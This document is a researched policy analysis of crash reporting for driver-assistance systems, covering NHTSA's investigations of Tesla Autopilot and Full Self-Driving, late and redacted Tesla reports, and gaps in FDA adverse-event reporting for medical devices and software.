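Mandatory crash reporting is weaker at detecting a problem that appears only as a rise in ordinary crashes. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says that more than a quarter of model year 2021 vehicles had Level 2 features, and that by model year 2025 one common form was available in about half of new vehicles. Reports should therefore increase even if driving with the system on is as safe as before. Without knowing the miles driven with these systems on, NHTSA can't tell whether reports are increasing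 faster than use. It could request the figures in an investigation, but it would first need a reason to open one.

The Alliance also complained that the data are not adjusted for the number of vehicles or miles driven, which limits their usefulness. It proposed collecting less data rather than adding mileage. It objected to continuing the order in its current form and asked NHTSA to drop Level 2 altogether, arguing that the driver remains in control and that other reporting rules already cover defects. It also asked NHTSA to shorten the 30-second window to 5 seconds, in line with a United Nations regulation, and to stop requiring reports on damage below $1,000. NHTSA replied that Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations and that 30 seconds remained appropriate.

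The Alliance has a better argument about the time reporting takes. NHTSA counts two hours for each report a company files, but carmakers also have to review crashes that turn out not to be reportable. Manufacturers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 crash claims and notices a year from 2018 to 2022 under a separate early-warning rule. If each took one extra hour to check, the burden would nearly double, to about 37,000 hours a year. That would still cost the industry less than $5 million a year at NHTSA's hourly rate. Not all of these crashes involve vehicles with driver assistance, though the proportion that do is growing.

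Consumer Reports supported the renewal but criticized the definition of notice. A carmaker has to report the crashes it learns about, but has no duty to set up its systems to detect them. Ford had programs that collected data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but had not designed them to transmit crash data. Consumer Reports proposed that any manufacturer with the technical ability to receive data or monitor its vehicles' performance should have to identify and report incidents.

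NHTSA responded that notice already covers information from any source, not just data sent by the car. This does not really answer the criticism, because even a broad definition of notice covers only information that reaches the company, and in the Ford case the information never did. Under the current rule, a carmaker that invests in crash detection files more reports and looks worse in the public data than one that doesn't, which can file very few and still comply fully.

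Consumer Reports and IIHS also objected to companies redacting their accounts of crashes. The order lets companies claim confidentiality for three items: the version of the system, whether the vehicle was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written account. NHTSA said that federal law limits what it can release, but that it would keep reviewing what companies had marked as confidential. It did not adopt IIHS's proposal to bar companies from redacting entire accounts.

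### The renewal and the permanent rule

NHTSA needs approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget to collect this information. The office last gave approval on March 6, 2023, for three years. In its first notice, on March 4, 2026, NHTSA asked for an "extension" of a current approval, but by late May it was asking for the "reinstatement" of a previous one. The approval therefore seems to have lapsed in between.

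A lapse could matter because, according to the May notice, nobody has to respond to a federal request for information that lacks a valid approval number. A company facing a penalty for a crash it failed to report during the gap might use this as a defense. Companies seem to have kept filing, since NHTSA's public files run to May 15, 2026, more than two months after the approval was due to end. The budget office does not appear to have announced a decision by early December.

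NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. According to Honigman, the agency said that in the proposal it would consider requiring companies to report fleet numbers and miles traveled, the same kind of information that in May 2026 it declined to add to the order. NHTSA originally planned to publish the proposal by November 2025. The Department of Transportation's July 2026 agenda still listed it as planned, according to Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), and NHTSA does not appear to have published it since. The current order expires in April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued it. Without a permanent rule by then, the agency would have to extend the order again or lose the reports.

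## Defect investigations into driver assistance

NHTSA defends its crash reporting order as an early-warning mechanism. One way to test this is to measure how long after the first crash the agency investigated the hazard and the manufacturer fixed it. NHTSA's documents give the dates needed for two investigations of Tesla.

### From a crash report to a recall

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation reviews crash reports, consumer complaints and data from manufacturers. If several incidents look alike, it can open a preliminary evaluation, which it later closes or upgrades to an engineering analysis. NHTSA has to make that upgrade before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. After a recall, it can open a recall query to check whether the remedy works.

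NHTSA can demand information from the manufacturer at every stage and seek daily fines if the manufacturer does not answer fully. The examples below come from three NHTSA letters to Tesla: *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) and *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024).

| Stage | Subject and date of letter | Some of what NHTSA demanded |
|---|---|---|
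| Preliminary evaluation | FSD in poor visibility, November 2024 | Every similar crash Tesla knew of, monthly mileage since 2016, Tesla's own assessment of the alleged defect |
| Engineering analysis | FSD in poor visibility, July 2026 | Internal emails, details of training data, counts of missed and false detections |
| Recall query | Autopilot, May 2024 | Weekly mileage with and without the remedy, the tests and reasoning behind each part of it |

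NHTSA asked for mileage in all three letters. Its investigators can therefore calculate crash rates that outsiders cannot, but only after they have opened a case.

The 2024 letter on FSD contained seven requests, and the 2026 letter contained 24. In the 2026 letter, NHTSA asked why Tesla had changed a warning about poor visibility from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asked whether 15 public posts and advertisements matched what the system can do. In one of the posts, Elon Musk replied "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" to a user who had asked about texting while using FSD.

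### Autopilot and inattentive drivers

Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. NHTSA first investigated it after a fatal crash on May 7, 2016, in which a Model S hit a tractor-trailer crossing a highway. NHTSA closed the investigation at the preliminary stage because it had not identified a defect trend, but said that closing it did not rule out a defect.

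On August 13, 2021, NHTSA opened a new evaluation because of eleven crashes since January 2018 in which Teslas had hit vehicles stopped at emergency scenes. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA22002) on June 8, 2022. By then it had dropped one crash from the group and added six. In the crashes with video, the driver would have been able to see the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022).

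In the eleven of these crashes with detailed data, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. Nine received no attention alert before the last minute, and four of those nine received none at all. A driver could apparently satisfy Tesla's attention check without watching the road.

NHTSA then reviewed 956 crashes, up to August 2023, in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. It set aside 489 of them, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot had not been fully on. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three types:

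- 211 crashes in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to
- 145 in which the car lost its grip on a wet or slippery road
- 111 in which the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident, and the car left the road

All the deaths were in the first group, where 13 crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) also gives 49 injuries for this group, but its table shows that these come from only the 143 crashes before September 2022, so the true number of injuries is probably higher.

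The strongest evidence about inattention is how long hazards were visible and how late drivers braked. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before the crash, and in 19 of those 59 it was visible for at least ten. Among 135 crashes in which NHTSA could determine the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers braked only in the last second or not at all.

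NHTSA concluded that Tesla was an industry outlier because it combined a weak check on drivers with a system that let them do too little. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off. The other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed on their own. This comparison of designs supports the finding better than crash counts could, because most of the other manufacturers relied mainly on customers to report crashes.

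### The recall and the query that followed

NHTSA began presenting its concerns to Tesla on October 16, 2023. On December 12 Tesla filed a recall of about 2 million vehicles, acknowledging that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". According to Electrek (2024), Tesla also made clear in the filing that it did not agree with NHTSA's findings.

The remedy was a software update that made the warnings larger on some models, tightened driver monitoring in certain situations and suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. It also added a setting that turns off cruise control along with Autosteer when a driver overrides the steering by accident, so that the car slows down noticeably.

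NHTSA closed EA22002 on April 25, 2024, and opened a recall query the same day. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of cars that already had the update, none with a reported injury. The crashes were of the same three types as before. NHTSA also tested cars with the cabin camera covered and found no difference in when the warnings began. The new cruise control setting was off by default on cars that received the update, and drivers could switch it on or off even while driving.

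NHTSA counted 20 crashes in about four and a half months, or between four and five a month. In the year to August 2023, Tesla had reported about 17 a month of these types. The drop of about three-quarters is not a reliable measure of the update's effect, because NHTSA's count was preliminary, excluded cars without the update, and may have missed reports that arrived later. The weekly mileage that NHTSA demanded would allow a proper comparison.

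Philip Koopman, who studies automated vehicle safety, doubted there was much analysis showing that Tesla's changes to Autopilot would improve safety, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*. If NHTSA finds the remedy inadequate, it could seek further changes or make Tesla limit where Autopilot works. The agency does not appear to have closed its query by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening it.

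### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

FSD relies entirely on cameras, so Tesla added software to detect when their visibility is poor and warn the driver. NHTSA calls this software the degradation detection system. The second investigation, PE24031, is about whether it works.

On November 28, 2023, a Tesla using Full Self-Driving killed a 71-year-old woman in Rimrock, Arizona. She had got out of her vehicle after an earlier collision, and the Tesla's driver was struggling with sun glare, according to CBT News. Notebookcheck lists three more crashes in poor visibility between January and May 2024, in California, Virginia and Ohio.

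NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on October 17, 2024, covering about 2.4 million Tesla vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists the four crash reports that prompted it. Tesla had filed all four under the Standing General Order, and none came from drivers' complaints.

NHTSA had found nine crashes by March 18, 2026, when it closed the evaluation and upgraded it to an engineering analysis. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reports that, in the crashes reviewed, the software had not recognized common conditions such as glare, or had warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla had developed an update, but its own analysis found that the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. Tesla also described gaps in how it recorded and labeled crash data, which NHTSA believes could have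 led to under-reporting.

The engineering analysis, EA26002, covers 3.2 million vehicles, a third more than the evaluation did when it began. NHTSA also listed six more recent crashes to examine. It sent its 24 requests on July 2, 2026, with answers due August 12. At Tesla's request, it later extended the deadline for eight answers to September 23, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). There appears to have been no recall by early December.

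Crash reports are less useful for finding dangerous behavior that has not yet caused many crashes. In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate evaluation of FSD running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. Of the 58 incidents NHTSA initially counted, 44 came from complaints, and only three of those 44 involved a crash. The other 14 came from mandatory reports and the media.

### How much of the delay came before a report

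| Step | Autopilot | Time since previous step | FSD in poor visibility | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First crash in the series | January 2018 | | November 28, 2023 | |
| Mandatory reporting | Order issued June 29, 2021 | 41 months | Fatal crash reported June 27, 2024 | 7 months |
| Preliminary evaluation | August 13, 2021 | 1.5 months | October 17, 2024 | 4 months |
| Engineering analysis | June 8, 2022 | 10 months | March 18, 2026 | 17 months |
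| Recall | December 12, 2023 | 18 months | None by early December 2026 | Over 8 months so far |

In the FSD case, NHTSA opened its evaluation 324 days after the fatal crash. Tesla first reported the crash under the order 212 days after it happened. The investigation documents do not show when Tesla learned of the crash, so the dates alone cannot establish that it missed the filing deadline.

Faster reporting would have saved less time than this suggests. NHTSA knew of four similar crashes when it opened the preliminary evaluation, and the fourth happened in May 2024. If it needed all four to see a pattern, prompt reports could have led it to open the evaluation at most about five months earlier. The evaluation then took 17 months, longer than all the earlier steps together.

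Tesla began developing its update on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Preparing the report may have drawn its engineers' attention to the problem, or the timing may be a coincidence. A manufacturer can correct software long before a regulator finishes investigating, but in March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released this update or which cars had it.

The delay in the Autopilot case is harder to divide up. For the first 41 months, no company had to report crashes under the order. NHTSA could have learned of the early crashes in other ways, but its documents do not show when it learned of them. Four of the crashes on its final list had happened by January 2020. If NHTSA had known of them then and acted on four crashes, as it did with FSD, it could have opened the case 19 months earlier. It also learned of some crashes very late, including a 2020 collision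 with a police car in Texas that Tesla reported in March 2022.

The length of the delay also depends on which crash is counted as the start. If the defect was that Autopilot let drivers stop paying attention, the 2016 crash may have been an earlier example, which would make the delay before the recall more than seven and a half years. In July 2023, a Tesla in Virginia again hit a tractor-trailer crossing its path, and NHTSA found that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash.

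The order therefore seems to have shortened the time between a first crash and an investigation, from 43 months to under 11. Two cases are too few to be sure, especially since far more Teslas were on the road by 2023, so similar crashes would have accumulated faster even without the order. Both cases also led to investigations, so they provide no evidence about hazards that NHTSA has missed. The order has not clearly brought remedies sooner. Tesla filed the Autopilot recall 28 months after NHTSA opened that case, and the FSD case has been open for almost 26 months without a recall.

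### An engaged system is not always the cause

NHTSA's review of Autopilot included 510 crashes that Tesla had reported under the order between August 2022 and August 2023. The review shows how often crashes that met the 30-second test for reporting fit the suspected defect.

| NHTSA's assessment | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of Tesla hit something in its path | 68 | 4 |
| Loss of grip | 92 | 0 |
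| Autosteer switched off by accident | 56 | 0 |
| FSD Beta in use | 60 | 1 |
| Another vehicle at fault | 82 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 50 | 4 |
| Too little information | 65 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 510 | 14 |

Only 216 of the 510 crashes (42 percent) and four of the 14 fatal crashes fell into the three types that led to the recall. In eight other fatal crashes, NHTSA found that another vehicle was at fault, the crash was unrelated or Autopilot was not fully on. Attributing all 14 fatal crashes to Autopilot would therefore have overstated its role considerably.

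Counting only crashes in which the system was on at the moment of impact would be the opposite error. In the crashes at emergency scenes, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact on average. In the detailed part of the review, NHTSA found 55 crashes in which drivers had accidentally switched off Autosteer, and 43 of those crashes happened less than five seconds after they did so. A narrow window could exclude crashes in which the system's design played a part. Even so, NHTSA's investigators used a 15-second window in their July 2026 letter about FSD.

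When NHTSA upgraded the Autopilot case, it explained that a driver's misuse of the system does not necessarily rule out a defect, particularly if the design makes that misuse foreseeable. Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal "Autopilot" Crash* (2026) describes the underlying problem as automation complacency, in which people who only have to supervise get bored and come to trust the system too much. An investigator therefore has to ask both whether the driver should have acted and whether the system made it likely that the driver would not.

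Sometimes the data needed to answer these questions do not exist. Tesla's cars can send crash data only if they have a cell signal and the antenna survives. Tesla usually receives data only on crashes that set off an air bag or a similar device, and NHTSA found that air bags deploy in 18 percent of crashes reported to the police. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office argued that the most serious crashes may be undercounted because they can destroy the equipment that sends the data. In a March 2026 report on crashes involving Ford's system, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) listed the lack of federal requirements for recording data among the safety problems it found.

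### The crash in Katy, Texas

On the evening of June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told the sheriff's office that a driver assistance system had been on. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving work, said the driver had overridden the system by fully pressing the accelerator. He also said that the car had reached 73 miles an hour and that the accelerator was still pressed after the crash.

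The NTSB's preliminary findings, published on July 15, support most of this account. The driver had engaged FSD but overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent, according to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). The car was going faster than 70 miles an hour on a street with a limit of 30. It went straight where the street ended and drivers had to turn right. The weather was clear, the road was dry and it was still light.

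Police had already charged the driver with manslaughter, alleging that he recklessly sped up and failed to brake, according to KPRC (2026). Court records also describe searches on his phone in May for phrases such as "tesla fsd too timid", according to Fox 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident*. The searches suggest he wanted the system to drive more assertively, but they don't show why he pressed the accelerator that evening. He told investigators the last thing he remembered was driving on a highway.

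On the evidence so far, the driver pressing the accelerator explains the car's speed much better than a fault in FSD does. Shepardson reported for Reuters that the findings support Tesla's argument that the driver caused the crash, but the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Its preliminary findings do not cover whether FSD was still steering after the override, what warnings the driver received, or whether he pressed the pedal on purpose. If drivers often press the accelerator because they find FSD too slow, investigators could also ask whether Tesla should have foreseen this and limited how much the car would accelerate toward the end of a street.

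NHTSA is conducting its own special crash investigation, a detailed study that can establish what happened in a single crash but is not a step in the recall process. The investigation is one of 46 that NHTSA has opened into Tesla's driver assistance or self-driving technology in the past decade, according to Fortune (2026). Under the reporting rules, the Katy crash counts as a fatal crash with a Level 2 system in use, as it would if FSD had accelerated by itself.

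### Two cars that stopped on the freeway

In Katy, investigators quickly published the most important data, but the public knows far less about two fatal crashes in October 2025. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes how one Model 3 stopped in a live lane of a Florida freeway and another did the same in Arizona. Other vehicles hit both cars from behind, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla confirmed in its reports that driver assistance was engaged and gave a speed of zero, but it had the written accounts and software versions redacted as confidential.

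The system may have braked for no good reason, it may have stopped the car because the driver had become unresponsive, or the driver may have intervened. These possibilities have very different implications for safety, but the public reports do not show which one occurred. An analyst who saw only that another vehicle had run into the Tesla might blame the other driver and miss a fault that had made the Tesla stop.

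Outside researchers can't tell these explanations apart, but NHTSA may be able to, because it receives the unredacted reports and can demand the video and vehicle logs. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports the same difficulty with three further fatal crashes identified by November 2026.

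## Audits of the reporting systems: missing, late and uninformative reports

Tesla took 212 days to report the fatal crash that led NHTSA to investigate Full Self-Driving in poor visibility. NHTSA has since identified many other Tesla reports that arrived months after the crash, and researchers have found about 600,000 late reports on medical devices. Both audits started from reports that companies had filed, so they measure delays fairly well. Estimating how many events nobody reported is much harder.

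### Late crash reports from Tesla

NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting, AQ25002, on August 19, 2025, according to NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025). Tesla had filed many reports several months or more after the crashes. The rules then in force required most of these reports within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice. Tesla sent many of the late reports in a single batch and the others on a rolling basis. NHTSA (2025) attributes the delays to a problem with Tesla's data collection, which Tesla said it had fixed.

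That October, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), listing more than 100 possibly late reports. NHTSA's questions suggest that the causes may have included outages in Tesla's database tools, interruptions in the flow of data from cars, and faults in the cars' communication modules. Tesla had also recognized that some of its data sources were not picking up crashes as intended, and had begun searching older data for crashes it should have reported. NHTSA asked whether Tesla had finished this search.

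These deadlines ran from the day Tesla received notice, so NHTSA asked for that date for each crash. The date may be disputed if crash data were on Tesla's computers for months before an employee looked at them. The order's definition of notice includes data sent by the car, which supports using the day the data arrived.

Comparing the dates in filed reports cannot reveal a crash that Tesla never reported. NHTSA's letter raises one possible case, citing a September 2025 article in The Independent about a crash that killed four people. Tesla blamed the crash on a drunk driver. NHTSA asked Tesla why it had not reported the crash and how it handles complaints and lawsuits when its own data do not support the allegations. Tesla may have had a valid reason for not reporting the crash, but a lack of supporting data would not be enough, because unverified information also counts as notice.

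Tesla's answers were due on November 21, 2025. NHTSA does not appear to have published an outcome by early December 2026.

### Late reports about medical devices

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examines about 4.4 million reports that the FDA received from September 2019 through December 2022. For each report, it compares the date the manufacturer said it learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report. The study covers all kinds of medical devices, not AI devices in particular.

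Manufacturers filed 71 percent of the reports within the 30 days allowed, 4.5 percent after 31 to 180 days, and 9.1 percent after more than 180 days. The other 15.5 percent had missing or invalid dates. The counts in the table come from *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, BMJ Group's press release about the study.

| Type of event | Reports | Known to be late | Share known to be late |
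|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |
| Total | 4,432,548 | 600,497 | 13.5% |

The press release opens by stating that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, but more than half of these have no usable dates, and some of those may have been on time. If the other dates are accurate, between 13.5 and 29 percent of reports were late.

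More than half of the late reports came from three manufacturers and 13 devices, so the average is a poor guide to any one company. The products with the most late reports included BD's infusion pumps, Medtronic's insulin pumps, and glucose monitors from Abbott and Dexcom, according to MedTech Dive. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4 percent of those on class III devices were late, compared with 6.9 percent for class I. (Device classes run in the opposite direction to recall classes, so class III devices carry the highest risk.)

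BD's explanation resembles Tesla's in that each company already held the relevant information but had not reported it. After an inspection in March 2020, BD reviewed 2 million service records going back to 2018 and found events it had not reported. A spokesperson told MedTech Dive that these were not delayed reports of customer complaints.

The study counted BD's reports as late, so BD must have entered dates from well before it filed. If it had instead entered the date when an employee found each old record, the same reports could have looked on time. Everhart and colleagues acknowledge that manufacturers may have misreported their dates, and they could not determine why reports were late. MacKenzie (2025), in *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events Were Submitted Past Regulatory*, quotes them as suggesting that some companies may have knowingly withheld information, while others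 may have needed time to verify events. The regulations do not allow late reporting for either reason.

The study may also understate lateness for the most urgent events. Some of these have a deadline of five work days, but the FDA's database does not show which ones. A report that arrived after 20 days could therefore count as on time even if the company missed the shorter deadline.

Late reporting can leave many people exposed to a hazard. Philips recalled more than 15 million sleep apnea machines and ventilators in 2021 because the foam that muffled their noise was breaking down. Journalists at the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica found that the company had accumulated thousands of adverse event reports before notifying the FDA. The hazard had nothing to do with AI, but a company could hold back complaints about software in the same way.

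Everhart and colleagues recommend that the FDA send warning letters, follow them with enforcement, and require companies to enter the date on which they learned of an event. Requiring the date would be a simple way to reduce undated reports, though it would not make the dates accurate. The FDA could also publish a list of companies that often report late.

### Summary reports and the hidden program

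Summary reports, which combine several similar events, save work when the FDA already understands a problem well, but they leave outsiders with less information about each event.

For about 20 years, the public could not see many of these reports. Under a program called alternative summary reporting, companies sent the FDA quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual reports. The agency accepted 5.7 million reports this way, and even device safety experts did not know about the program, according to KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm*. Companies used it to report more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions in 2017 alone. According to MassDevice, the program covered about 100 devices, and Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, said he had never heard of it. A doctor who searched the public database for one of these devices could easily have concluded that it was safer than it was.

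KFF Health News reported that the FDA revoked most of the exemptions in 2017 as it prepared a program that would require public summaries. The agency announced the end of alternative summary reporting in 2019. The public program, the Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program, continues. It covers only malfunctions, and manufacturers must include a written account in each summary. Under a 2024 FDA notice, manufacturers must still report a malfunction individually when the agency considers this necessary to protect public health.

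However, a study published in *The BMJ* in November 2026 found that companies had relied more on summary reporting since then. According to Kenner, the FDA had continued to allow the practice through exemptions it never made public. The study found that 57 percent of the summary reports described an adverse event with no identified device or use problem, and that in 38 percent the manufacturer had selected "insufficient information" for the device problem. The count also left out nearly 12,000 events because manufacturers had entered some summaries as single events.

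The 57 percent figure is high compared with recent reports. In openFDA data for May to September 2026, the code for an event with no identified problem makes up less than 6 percent of all device problem codes. The comparison is rough, because a report can have several codes and the two datasets cover different periods. The code is sometimes correct, since a patient can develop an infection after surgery even if the implant has no fault. But if a company uses it for dozens of events at once, an analyst has little chance of noticing that some of them had a common cause.

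The study covers all medical devices, so its percentages may not hold for AI devices. Summary reporting could still affect many AI devices, since most of those Ren and colleagues studied were eligible for it. Individual reports on AI devices also have large gaps, including the missing event locations that Babic and colleagues found. Software can't easily make up for poor records. When Ong and colleagues tried to sort adverse event reports and safety notices with language-processing tools, the tools were not accurate enough and the team had to screen reports by hand.

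### Blacked-out accounts of crashes

Companies' written accounts of crashes are often the only public evidence of what a driver assistance system did. According to Lambert, Tesla has redacted 99.9 percent of its accounts, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. Since Tesla files about 85 percent of all Level 2 reports, the public can read the accounts in at most about 15 percent of them. Lambert says Tesla's practice began in 2019, but that must be a mistake if it refers to these reports, because NHTSA did not order companies to file them until 2021.

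Tesla also redacts the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. It discloses the city, the month and time of the crash, the vehicle, the type of road and the speed before the crash. Lambert uses these details to match reports to fatal crashes in the local news. This works only for crashes that journalists covered, and a match may not show what the software did.

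Tesla claims that the redacted details are confidential business information. The claim is more plausible for a software version than for a description of a car hitting a barrier. Other carmakers disclose such descriptions, which makes it harder to believe that every one of Tesla's contains a trade secret. NHTSA's chief counsel decides whether a company's claim is valid. In a letter to the agency, Senator Markey's office (2026) argued that NHTSA appears to have the authority to reject such claims but does not use it with Tesla.

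NHTSA's staff still see the full reports, but outsiders cannot check whether the agency has missed a pattern. By contrast, MAUDE's written accounts of medical device incidents are public, so researchers who doubted a "death" code for the glucose monitor could read the account behind it.

### How many problems hospital staff report

There appears to be no reliable estimate of the reporting fraction for AI-enabled medical devices, but surveys of health workers give a rough indication for medical devices in general. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* (2026) combined surveys from several places. In 16 surveys with 4,881 respondents, about 45 percent had ever encountered an adverse event involving a device (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 56). In 17 surveys with 5,373 respondents, about 17 percent had ever reported one (12 to 24).

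Dividing 17 by 45 suggests that about 38 percent of the people who had encountered an event had ever reported one. The reporting fraction could be lower or higher, because the surveys counted people rather than events. If 100 nurses each encounter five separate events during their careers and 38 of them report one event each, they have reported 38 of 500 events, or about 8 percent. If five nurses see the same pump fail and one of them reports it, only 20 percent of the nurses have reported something, but the reporting fraction is 100 percent.

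The results also varied greatly between surveys. I² was about 96 percent for both figures, which means that nearly all of the variation reflects real differences between the surveys rather than chance. The true figure in any given hospital may be far from the 17 percent average. Some reports may never have left the hospital, so the share that reached a regulator could be even lower.

Some staff do not know where to report. *Reporting adverse events related to medical devices* surveyed intensive care nurses at an academic hospital in Saudi Arabia. More than 66 percent had experienced technical or use errors with devices, but only 2 percent could name the national reporting system. The Saudi regulator received just 114 reports in 2017. American hospitals are legally required to report and often have staff who handle reporting, so this result is weak evidence of how many events they report.

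There is even less evidence on software. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found 215 adverse event reports under product codes for stand-alone medical software from 2015 to 2019, or about one in 24,000 of the 5.1 million reports the FDA received on all devices. Hospitals used far less of this software than pumps, implants and catheters, and the count leaves out software built into other devices, so it would be low even if staff reported every problem. It would also be low if staff seldom recognized software errors or thought of them as device problems.

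In all these cases, compliance with the reporting rules can be much higher than the reporting fraction. Suppose an AI program contributes to 100 serious injuries, staff recognize its role in ten, and they report eight of the ten. They have reported 80 percent of the injuries they knew they had to report, but the reporting fraction is 8 percent. Stricter enforcement could add at most two reports. The program's role in the other 90 injuries would be discovered only if someone checked its answers against what happened to the patients.

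### Crashes that a carmaker never hears about

Even a carmaker whose vehicles transmit data does not learn of every crash. Tesla may not receive data if a car is out of cell range or if the crash destroys the equipment that sends it. According to Senator Markey's office, such damage has reportedly kept Tesla from receiving data on several fatal crashes.

Tesla also usually receives no data on less violent crashes, in which no air bag deploys. NHTSA puts the share of police-reported crashes with an air bag deployment at 18 percent, which is the closest it has come to estimating what share of crashes Tesla receives data on. This figure does not estimate the share of reportable crashes that are reported, because most crashes without an air bag deployment would not need a report.

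Suppose the police record 100 crashes with a Level 2 system on. Air bags deploy in 18 of them, and another ten (an invented number) involve a trip to the hospital or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Under the current rules, 28 crashes would be reportable, but a carmaker that relied entirely on air bag data would learn of only 18 of them, or 64 percent. It would miss crashes in which a car badly injures a pedestrian without hitting hard enough to set off an air bag.

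Police reports, news stories and lawsuits can fill some of these gaps. They are most likely to alert a carmaker to fatal crashes, though sometimes only after weeks or months, as happened with Ford's BlueCruise. Tesla's late reports suggest that it also sometimes learned of crashes indirectly, since some list the source as a data privacy request, a verbal notification from an employee, or the NTSB. A carmaker may never learn from any of these sources about a crash that breaks a passenger's arm but attracts no publicity.

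Most other carmakers receive less data from their cars than Tesla does, so their reporting fraction is probably lower. NHTSA could estimate it by sampling police crash records, finding out which cars had driver assistance engaged, and checking how many of those crashes the manufacturers had reported. Finding out whether the system was engaged is difficult because a police officer may have no way to tell, and some cars do not keep the necessary data.

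### Harm that the rules do not cover

Some harm would go unreported even if everyone complied with the rules, because they cover only certain products and kinds of event. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that supports doctors' decisions is not a medical device. To qualify for this exclusion, the software must not analyze medical images or signals, and the doctor must be able to independently review the basis for its recommendations. If such a program recommends the wrong drug and a patient is injured, neither the hospital nor the software company has to report it under Part 803.

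A program that reads a head scan is a medical device, while one that suggests a treatment based on the patient's written record may not be, and a doctor might not notice that different rules apply. The FDA explains in guidance how it interprets this boundary. If it stopped classifying a group of products as devices, reports about them could fall even though patients were no safer, much as NHTSA's narrower rules reduced the number of crashes that companies had to report.

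Consumer chatbots usually fall outside these rules too. Whether a product is a medical device depends mainly on its intended use, so a general-purpose chatbot does not become one merely because people ask it about chest pain. If a chatbot tells someone with a heart attack to rest at home, the company does not have a device manufacturer's duty to report the case to the FDA, and the user may never tell a doctor about the advice. Lawsuits and news stories can reveal individual cases, but most bad advice leads to neither.

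Researchers can look for errors directly instead of relying on incident reports. In the Kenyan study of a language model that advised clinicians, reviewers found harmful recommendations by checking records of patient encounters. Such reviews are expensive, and their results apply only to the clinics and software version examined.

Road safety rules have a similar gap, because NHTSA's order counts an event as a crash only if there is a physical impact. If a robotaxi stops in front of an ambulance and the patient dies because of the delay, the operator does not have to report it as a crash. Senator Markey's office cites officials' account of five Waymo robotaxis blocking first responders during a shooting. It also says former Tesla workers saw near misses with children in videos from cars using FSD. In a letter, the office urges NHTSA to require reports of blocked emergency vehicles, sudden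 stops and traffic violations.

Such reports would let NHTSA see dangerous behavior before it injured anyone, but the agency would have to define the events carefully. A robotaxi may stop suddenly because of a software error or because a child has run into the road. If operators had to report every sudden stop, NHTSA could receive many reports about cars that had behaved correctly.

### Reports that overstate the harm

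Reports can also lead to overcounting when they describe harm that the product did not cause, as with the two deaths among users of DarioHealth's glucose monitor. MedTech Dive, citing Everhart and colleagues, reports that companies often classify patient deaths as injuries or malfunctions. A count based on the "death" code alone therefore includes some unrelated deaths and omits some that the device may have caused.

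Duplicate reports can also inflate a count, to varying degrees. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension* examined reports on a procedure for high blood pressure and warned about duplicates, but a manual review found no definite ones. Duplicates are harder to recognize when reports lack a date or location, and both are often missing from reports on AI devices.

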